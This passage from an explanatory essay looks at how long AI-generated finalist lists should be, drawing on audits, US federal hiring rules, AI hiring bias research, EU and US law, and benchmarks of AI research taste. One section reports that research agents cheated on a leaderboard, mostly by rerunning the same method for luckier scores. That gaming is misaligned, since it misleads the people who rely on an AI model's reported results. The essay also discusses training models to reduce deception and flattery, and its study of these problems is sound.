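The group can spread these checks over many migrations, for example by reviewing two removed plans from each of 30 migrations. The result is then an average, which could hide a few migrations in which the ranker did badly. If the group wants separate results for routine and unusual migrations, it needs 60 checks for each type.

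If the second person finds one wrongly cut plan among m checked, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/m, which is 8% for 60 checks instead of 5%. The limit holds only if the second person recognises every wrongly cut plan. If they recognise seven in ten, they need 86 clean checks instead of 60 to bring the limit below 5%, and 429 instead of 300 to bring it below 1%.

Random checks can reveal that a ranker often cuts good plans, but they are poor at finding the single best plan. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular plan among 1,020, the second person would have to read 969 of them. A group that cares about the best plan should therefore test the ranker on whole pools instead of sampling individual plans. Experts would find the best plan in each of 60 smaller pools, and the group would check whether the ranker had listed it. If the ranker had listed it every time, it would miss the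 best plan in fewer than about 5% of such pools.

### What a high rate of top choices shows

The group can also record how often reviewers pick the ranker's first choice, which takes no extra reading. This rate limits how many outcomes a reviewer can change. If the head of IT picks the top plan in 97 of 100 migrations, she changes the outcome in three at most. In the fixed-list example, the ranker's first choice is the best plan only 60% of the time, so she would leave at least 37 of its 40 mistakes uncorrected.

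The hospital can't tell from the rate alone why she agrees. If the ranker is right 97% of the time, even a careful reviewer would pick the top plan almost every time. The hospital therefore has to compare her rate with the rate it would expect from a careful reviewer. In the fixed-list example, a careful and independent reviewer would pick the top plan about 54% of the time, while an otherwise careful reviewer who picks it without checking in every fifth case would do so about 64% of the time. Telling the two reviewers apart takes about 190 cases, and the hospital can work out the 54% only if it has already tested the ranker and the reviewer.

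A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, since someone who picks at random from four plans chooses the top one only 25% of the time. The rate also gives no information about the plans that the ranker cut. The head of IT could pick the second, third and fourth plans from the cloud company's ranker as often as the first, and the records would still go to the same servers.

### The rule of three in US federal hiring

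When a ranking used in hiring makes a mistake, the people it removes are worse off. Hiring also has the longest record of arguments about list size. In *The Rule of …* (2025), Kupor, the director of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), traces the federal "rule of three" to an 1871 law. The rule was meant to base hiring on merit instead of friendship, so managers could choose only from the three people with the best results, usually in an exam. Three was a compromise, because an earlier proposal of one name seemed too restrictive. If none of the three was suitable, the manager had to start over.

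The main criticism was that no exam is good enough to justify such a short list. In Government Executive's *Merit board renews fight against 'rule of three' hiring law* (2001), John Palguta of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), an agency that guards the merit system, objects that no selection process can pick out the best three of 200 applicants. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 200 people apply, and exam scores correlate with later performance at either 0.5 or 0.3:

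| Names on the list | Best applicant is on it (correlation 0.5) | Best applicant is on it (correlation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 8% |
| 10 | 38% | 20% |
| 20 | 54% | 32% |

With the weaker exam, the manager needs to see about nine names to get the same coverage as three names from the better exam. MSPB's *The Rule of Three in Federal Hiring* (1995) likewise recommends that agencies refer more candidates when their tests are worse at distinguishing between them.

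MSPB reviewed 1,069 of the lists that managers had received. Candidates often had identical scores, and many offices broke the ties with random numbers, so chance decided which of the tied applicants made the list. Offices used random numbers for three in five lists drawn from standing registers and for one in four lists made for a particular vacancy.

But the review also found that the rule did less harm than its critics believed. More than a third of the lists for individual vacancies had only one or two names, so the limit of three excluded nobody in those cases. Managers could have asked for more names but rarely did. MSPB concluded that three is a bad maximum but a useful minimum, because it ensures that managers have a choice.

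Congress eventually adopted much the same view. Since 2010, a presidential memorandum had required agencies to sort applicants into broad quality groups instead of using the rule of three. Managers could choose anyone in the top group, but an applicant who scored 100 counted the same as one who scored 80. A law for the 2019 fiscal year abolished the rule of three and required agencies to refer a "sufficient number" of names, at least three. OPM's *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025) implements this "rule of many". It took effect on 7 November 2025, and OPM set 9 March 2026 as the deadline for full compliance.

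Under the new rule, an agency scores and ranks the applicants and sets the length of the list in one of four ways:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Cut-off score based on the test and an analysis of the job | Everyone whose score predicts success in the job |
| Cut-off score based on business necessity | As many people as the agency can afford to interview |
| Fixed number | The top 15 |
| Fixed percentage | The top 25% |

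The second method bases the list size on how many candidates the reviewer can handle. The last two also include everyone who ties with the last person on the list, so chance no longer decides which of the tied candidates make it. According to OPM's *Rule of Many Frequently Asked Questions*, agencies may still use quality groups instead, but not the rule of three. Hinton (2026) sent agencies this guidance and a sample policy on 13 January 2026 in *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate Ranking*.

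An agency must choose the method before it advertises the job, name it in the advertisement and document it so that outsiders can review it. Otherwise, a manager could look at the scores and then set the list size to stop just above an applicant she disliked or to include a friend. One organisation also wanted OPM to hide the list size from the people who score the applications. OPM declined, arguing that fixing the method in advance and auditing the agencies were enough.

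The federal ranking also has an aim besides finding the best worker, which is to give military veterans the preference required by law. In an OPM example with a cut-off of 95, two veterans who scored 85 and 86 make the list with their extra points, while a non-veteran who scored 89 doesn't. Unlike the cloud company's preference for its own servers, the preference for veterans is public, and anyone can work out its effect on the list.

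These rankings may increasingly come from AI. *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OPM encouraged agencies to use AI in hiring and was exploring new AI tools for the government's recruitment systems.

### What recruiters changed in an AI's ranking

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied what happens when recruiters can look beyond an AI's list. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has a database of more than 180,000 CVs. For each vacancy, its AI recommends 100 candidates. Recruiters can use or skip this list, and either way they can search the database by hand. They then contact about 23 people on average. The search results hide names, photos, ages and gender.

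Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates and 0.7 means that women's chances were 70% of men's. In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the AI's list, the ratio changed from stage to stage:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top picks | 0.710 |
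| Recruiters' picks from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' picks from their own search afterwards | 0.876 |
| All the people they contacted | 0.854 |

The figure reached 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list. The imbalance therefore shrank when recruiters chose from the AI's list and was smallest among the people they found outside it. A reviewer who has to choose from a finalist list can't look outside it.

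Showing recruiters more of the AI's ranking wouldn't have had the same effect. Over all vacancies, the ratio was 0.699 for the AI's top picks and 0.642 for its full list of 100. A constant penalty for women would produce the opposite pattern, so the bias must work in some other way. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned the bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

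The researchers conclude that people and AI together are fairer than either alone, because looking at the AI's list seems to improve the search that follows. The study can't establish this, since recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others to begin with. It's also unclear how recruiters could have deliberately corrected a gender imbalance when they couldn't see anyone's gender.

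The ratio compares the people selected with everyone in the database, not only those qualified for the job, so it needs to be interpreted with care. If most vacancies were for electricians and carpenters, it would be below 1 even if selection were fair. Kaya and Bogers use the American "80% rule" to illustrate which values might be acceptable, but warn that it may not suit Europe. OPM has since removed the guidelines behind that rule from its hiring regulations. The study also doesn't show who was hired, although candidates were at least as likely to respond well when the selection was more balanced.

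Jobindex handled about 2,200 of these vacancies a month. An agency of that size could audit its ranker by adding one random CV to every tenth list, which would produce 300 checks in about six weeks.

Recruiters may also get less careful as the AI improves, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel." Kaya and Bogers cite his experiments, in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but, with a better one, did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

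AI can also remove people before anyone ranks them. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI often helped write the job requirements and interview questions, and summarised the interviews. If an AI adds an unnecessary degree requirement, good applicants without the degree may never apply, so a sample of applicants ranked below the cut won't include them. The interviews can't show how common this is, since the sample was small and included only people who used such tools. But an audit of a hiring system should cover the job description as well as the ranking.

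### Who made the decision, in law

A company that uses a finalist list can point to the person who made the final choice, but no person rejected the applicants left off the list. Courts have begun to consider whether the automated system decided those applications.

EU data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores (case C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan.

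The judgment concerns credit scores, but its reasoning seems to fit applicants removed by a ranking even better. A lender can still look at an applicant with a bad score, whereas an employer who sees only the top four applicants rejects the rest solely because of the ranking. A record of how often people pick the top candidate could also matter in court as evidence of how strongly they rely on the system.

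Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including those that filter job applications. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The article doesn't mention finalist lists, but someone who never sees a rejected application can hardly reverse the rejection. The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

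In the United States, the leading case is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Mobley alleges that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and maintains that its tools don't make hiring decisions. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that Workday acted as the employers' "agent" because they had delegated to it rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company that supplies only the ranking may therefore be liable for discrimination, even if its customers make every final choice.

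Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue the age claim together. The court treated the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as an alleged common policy. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed in June 2026 to have the claims under California law removed, and that in July the judge refused to let it immediately appeal a ruling that allows applicants to argue that the software disadvantaged older people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

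Lawyers at Duane Morris point out that the June decision isn't a final ruling on the merits, so the applicants still have to prove their case. They will need data on the people the software screened out, which an employer that keeps only its finalists' files won't have.

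## Using finalist lists for AI-written research proposals, code and training answers

An AI system can write as many candidate proposals, programs or answers as its owner will pay for, whereas an employer gets only the applications people send. There are soon far more candidates than anyone can read, so labs that use AI for research or programming face the hospital's problem every day. Some of these labs also use people's choices to train the next model.

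### How many candidates reach a person

Several coding tools let a programmer ask for multiple attempts at a task and keep the best. OpenAI added this to Codex, its programming agent, in June 2025, and the code editor Cursor has let users run up to eight agents on one request since October 2025. Choosing among that many attempts is hard. Danqing Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, points out that even two versions of a program may be too much to compare, because people have to read and run the code.

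Some AI science systems rank hypotheses before scientists decide which to test. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, compares its hypotheses in pairs and gives them ratings like those of chess players. OpenAI has started to test whether a model can also help scientists decide. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, a test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

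A ranker shouldn't order hypotheses by likelihood alone, though. Testing a hypothesis with a 99% chance of being supported gives only about 0.08 bits of information on average, while testing one with even odds gives 1 bit.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports figures for a whole pipeline in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals on AI safety, each suitable for a four-month project. The model wrote them in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for.

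| Step | Proposals left per question |
|---|---|
| The model writes 20 batches of four | 80 |
| An AI grader keeps the best of each batch | 20 |
| An AI agent selects for quality and variety, with some human feedback | 3 |
| Researchers score and rank what is left | 3 shown |

Narrowing 80 proposals to three takes 4.7 bits of information, and choosing one of the three takes at most 1.6. The AI agent also used a questionable measure of quality, how closely a proposal resembled one of 93 human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved the proposals but made them less novel.

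The surviving proposals weren't especially good. The researchers rated them on a scale where 1 means a typical AI idea, 2 means weak for a human and 5 means the level of a full-time researcher. Of their ratings, 49% were 1 or 2, and only 14% were 4 or 5. Anyone choosing among three such proposals needs to be able to reject them all, as much as the head of IT does.

### Whether AI can pick the better proposal

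Baig and colleagues built this pipeline to test how well AI models judge research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores.

The resulting benchmark, also called TASTE, has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model gets the pair right if it prefers the proposal the researcher scored higher. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time and the weakest about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

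Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so their ranking means little.

The human figure is also shaky. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. More importantly, these are pairs with a clear winner. When the researchers first scored proposals alone, they agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

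Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement across all pairs was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and was higher still where the two-point gap also applied. Talking seems to have improved people's sense of when they were right more than it improved their accuracy. A lab that uses finalist lists should therefore ask reviewers how sure they are and let them answer "about equal", as Baig and colleagues did.

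In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another reader worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. People with a day to think might do better, and so might models that could search the web.

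The most worrying result for finalist lists is that Fable 5 seems to do much worse when two proposals answer the same question. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score was 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. That is a small sample, but a finalist list usually consists of rival answers to one question.

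The likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A lab can easily reduce both problems by hiding the question after checking that every proposal addresses it, and by asking for each comparison in both orders.

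All the proposals in TASTE had already passed the AI grader, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model rejects the worst of the 80. A model may do that well even if it can't pick the better of two proposals that passed.

### A knockout with 64 proposals

The two rates, 60% and 77%, are enough for a rough estimate of how long a list of proposals should be. Suppose 64 proposals meet in knockout rounds, like players in a tennis tournament. The ranker judges the early rounds until k finalists are left, and a person judges the rest. The best proposal has to win six comparisons in a row. With four finalists, the ranker judges four of these and the person two, so the best proposal wins with probability

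0.60⁴ × 0.77² = 0.077

In the terms of the general formula for list size, coverage is 0.60⁴, or 13%, and selection accuracy is 0.77², or 59%.

The table repeats the calculation for other list sizes, and for a ranker that is right 50% or 70% of the time. The reading time assumes ten minutes per proposal. The 77% accuracy comes from researchers who worked in pairs, so a lab that wants that accuracy should count two people's time.

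| Finalists (k) | Person's comparisons | Reading time | Ranker right 50% | Ranker right 60% | Ranker right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 1.6% | 4.7% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 40 minutes | 3.7% | 7.7% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 7 | 80 minutes | 5.7% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| 16 | 15 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 8.8% | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| 64 | 63 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 20.8% | 20.8% | 20.8% |

Each doubling of the list replaces one of the ranker's judgements with one of the person's. With the 60% ranker, this multiplies the chance of success by 0.77/0.60, or about 1.28, and roughly doubles the number of comparisons the person makes. To double the chance of success, the lab must make the list about seven times as long.

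Doubling the length of the list helps more when the ranker is weaker. Each doubling multiplies success by 1.54 if the ranker is right 50% of the time, but by only 1.10 if it is right 70% of the time. Above 77%, a longer list reduces success. A weak ranker therefore justifies a long list, provided that the reviewer is clearly better than the ranker and has time to review it.

Improving the ranker may be a better use of effort than reading more proposals. For a lab that shows four proposals, raising the ranker's accuracy from 60% to 70% improves the result from 7.7% to 14.2%. Keeping the old ranker and showing 16 proposals improves it to only 12.7% and adds two hours of reading for reviewers.

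The example overstates the benefit of long lists, because it assumes that the person is right 77% of the time however many comparisons she makes. If doubling the list from eight to 16 tired her enough to lower that rate below about 72%, the longer list would do worse. TASTE suggests that this could happen. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and people who have more to read will probably misread more.

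It also treats every pair as equally hard. The 60% and 77% come from pairs with a clear winner, but finalists have beaten several rivals and tend to be close in quality, so the person has to make the hardest comparisons. If people were right only 53% of the time, as on the unfiltered pairs, they would find the best of 64 proposals 2.2% of the time by judging them all, compared with 1.6% by picking at random. In that case no list size would help much, and the lab should have its reviewers spend their time agreeing on what makes a good proposal. In 21% of the disagreements, the researchers differed over how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

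Like Donahue's model, the example counts only the best proposal as a success and assumes errors are independent. "Best" means the proposal a confident researcher would prefer. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful research.

### When the lab can measure results

AI does much better where the lab can try candidates and measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small AI models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up, train the model for about half an hour and get a score on several public benchmarks. The score then went on a shared leaderboard.

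The agents tried 1,601 methods. That is too many for anyone to read carefully, but nobody had to because the benchmarks ranked them. For each problem, the top method on the leaderboard also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

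Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't quite fair. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could try repeatedly. But another test supported the result. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Since human direction had no measurable benefit, having people choose from a list of ideas would mostly have added time to this task.

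*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a similar advantage in designing experiments. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and interpreted the results while another AI wrote the code. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by human experts, though the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. The researchers had fixed the problems in advance, and Claude could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, whereas the models in TASTE had to judge proposals without such feedback.

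It isn't clear how far AI can be trusted with the parts of research in between. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If that holds elsewhere, a lab should show its reviewers eight questions with one design each rather than two questions with four designs each. But *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse when it compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers published the following year. The models matched the broad directions much better than the concrete approaches.

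The two results may not conflict. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely a proposal resembled later publications, so an excellent design that nobody had thought of would count as a miss. A lab can have reviewers score questions and designs separately to find out whether its own ranker is weaker on questions or designs, then show people more options where it is weaker.

### What is left for the reviewer to check

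Measured results make the ranker more reliable, which justifies a shorter list. Suppose 60% of an AI's attempts at a coding task are right, and the automated tests pass every right attempt but also some wrong ones. The programmer sees either one or two of the attempts that passed. When she sees two and exactly one is right, she picks it 80% of the time.

| Wrong attempts that the tests catch | One attempt shown | Two shown |
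|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% right | 81% right |
| 90% | 94% right | 97% right |

Reading a second attempt gains 13 points when the tests are poor but about three when they are good, so with good tests the programmer may do better to spend that time checking the attempt she has. These figures are invented and assume that attempts fail independently, though attempts by the same model often don't.

When methods are ranked by measured score, one can come first through luck, and this problem grows with the size of the pool. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. If all 150 were equally good and differed only by measurement noise, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues caught, an agent exploited this noise by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

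The remedy is to retest a few finalists on something new. To choose a method for their final tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on the leaderboard and picked the one that scored highest on the unseen benchmark, using that score in place of a reviewer's judgement. They then ran an audit in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

People are still needed for whatever the benchmarks leave out. The agents' methods had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check for this reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though they all made the model worse at following instructions, and for five of the problems the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. A person who saw the top three methods and their side effects in a table might well have preferred the runner-up. For measurable problems, then, a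 list of two or three with the side effects shown seems enough, and the reviewer's main job is to decide what the lab should measure.

Many important problems in AI safety can't be measured yet. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. For these problems, labs must again rely on proposals, rankers that score near chance, and people who often disagree.

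### Choices as training data

A reviewer's choice of finalist can also serve as training data. Developers have trained language models on such choices for years, and the number of options shown affects how much they learn from each choice. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that led to ChatGPT, people ranked four to nine answers to the same request. Danqing Shi explains that OpenAI split each ranking into every possible pair of answers, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons.

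These comparisons overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking can't add anything by placing A above C. Counting bits shows how much a list really conveys at most:

| What the person does | Pairs it produces | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two answers | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the best of four | 3 | 2 |
| Ranks four | 6 | 4.6 |
| Ranks nine | 36 | 18.5 |

OpenAI found that treating overlapping pairs as separate examples made the model fit them too closely, so it trained on all the pairs from each list together.

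In a common later design, people see two answers side by side and pick the better one. Newer interfaces are designed to get more information from each choice or to help people choose better. One, for AI agents that learn to move in a simulation, lets people compare whole groups of similar behaviours at once. In another, an AI breaks two answers into claims and links the ones that correspond, and the person still picks one of the two answers. This breakdown makes differences easier to find, but the reader may miss a claim that the AI fails to extract.

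Developers may also need fewer human choices than before. Chen and colleagues note that Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. In their own study, Claude Sonnet 5 chose about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using simple templates and public datasets. Training on these examples raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

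### A ranker that learns what the reviewer likes

A lab can use the same kind of data to improve its ranker. The usual method gives every candidate a score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training raises the scores of the candidates she picked and lowers the scores of those she passed over until the formula fits her choices. The ranker then fills the next list with the highest-scoring candidates. If she picks good proposals for good reasons, the lists get better. But training doesn't separate her judgement from her habits, so the ranker learns both.

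Suppose she has a mild liking for familiar techniques, and picks the familiar proposal 60% of the time when two are equally good. Training then gives familiar proposals a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Suppose too that one proposal in ten is unfamiliar, that both kinds are equally good on average, and that the ranker is otherwise perfect. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, which means that she picks the better of two proposals a standard deviation apart 73% of the time. The ranker picks four finalists from 1,024:

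| | Before it learns from her | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar proposals among the finalists | 10% | 3% |
| Lists with at least one unfamiliar proposal | 34% | 12% |

A preference for familiar proposals that barely affects a single choice removes most unfamiliar ones from a short list, because only the highest-scoring proposals make the list. The reviewer then applies the same preference again when she picks. The ranker seems to her to have improved, since the lists contain more of what she likes and she agrees with its first choice more often.

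Her choices also become less useful as oversight, because the ranker now shares her systematic mistakes and she can't correct them.

Models do seem to learn habits of this kind. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. This raised the scores of some models but not others. Most of the labels came from a few of the ten researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92, and four supplied none. A ranker trained on those labels would learn that one researcher's taste more than the field's.

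Several things limit the damage. The ranker can't learn a reviewer's random mistakes, only her consistent ones, and because it averages over many choices, it may judge more consistently than she does. Her bias also doesn't have to grow from round to round. If the ranker learns from comparisons within a list, an unfamiliar proposal still loses to an equally good familiar one 60% of the time. If the lab instead trains the ranker on how often each kind of proposal gets picked, the bias grows, because reviewers can't pick proposals they never see. Auditing the cut, by putting some lower-ranked candidates on the list, continues to provide comparisons for kinds of proposals that have nearly disappeared from it.

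A lab can also train the ranker on one group's choices and have a different group choose from the lists, so that the reviewers won't share all the habits the ranker has learned. The lab should test the ranker against people whose choices weren't used to train it, as Baig and colleagues did when they compared each label with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

Using several AI models is a weaker safeguard against similar options than it seems. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) gave nine models 100 open-ended requests, and on 93 of them the models' answers overlapped more than chance would predict. They cite evidence that the people who rate answers for training prefer familiar, typical ones, which may be one cause of the overlap. To find less typical ideas, they prompt each model for long lists many times and look for ideas that are rare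 but recur. These are less likely to be random slips, so they may deserve a place on a list that would otherwise hold four versions of the usual answer.

But novelty doesn't guarantee quality. Chen and colleagues ran some agents under a rule that rejected any method that wasn't new enough. In the conversational audit, the resulting method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

The strongest correction is to train the ranker on how the chosen proposals turned out, not on which ones the reviewer chose. Proposals that use techniques familiar to the reviewer then score higher only if those techniques work better. But the lab must wait at least four months for the result of a four-month project, and it learns nothing about the proposals it didn't fund. It could set aside a small part of its budget for proposals that the ranker scored highly but the reviewer rejected, and for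 a few that both rated poorly.
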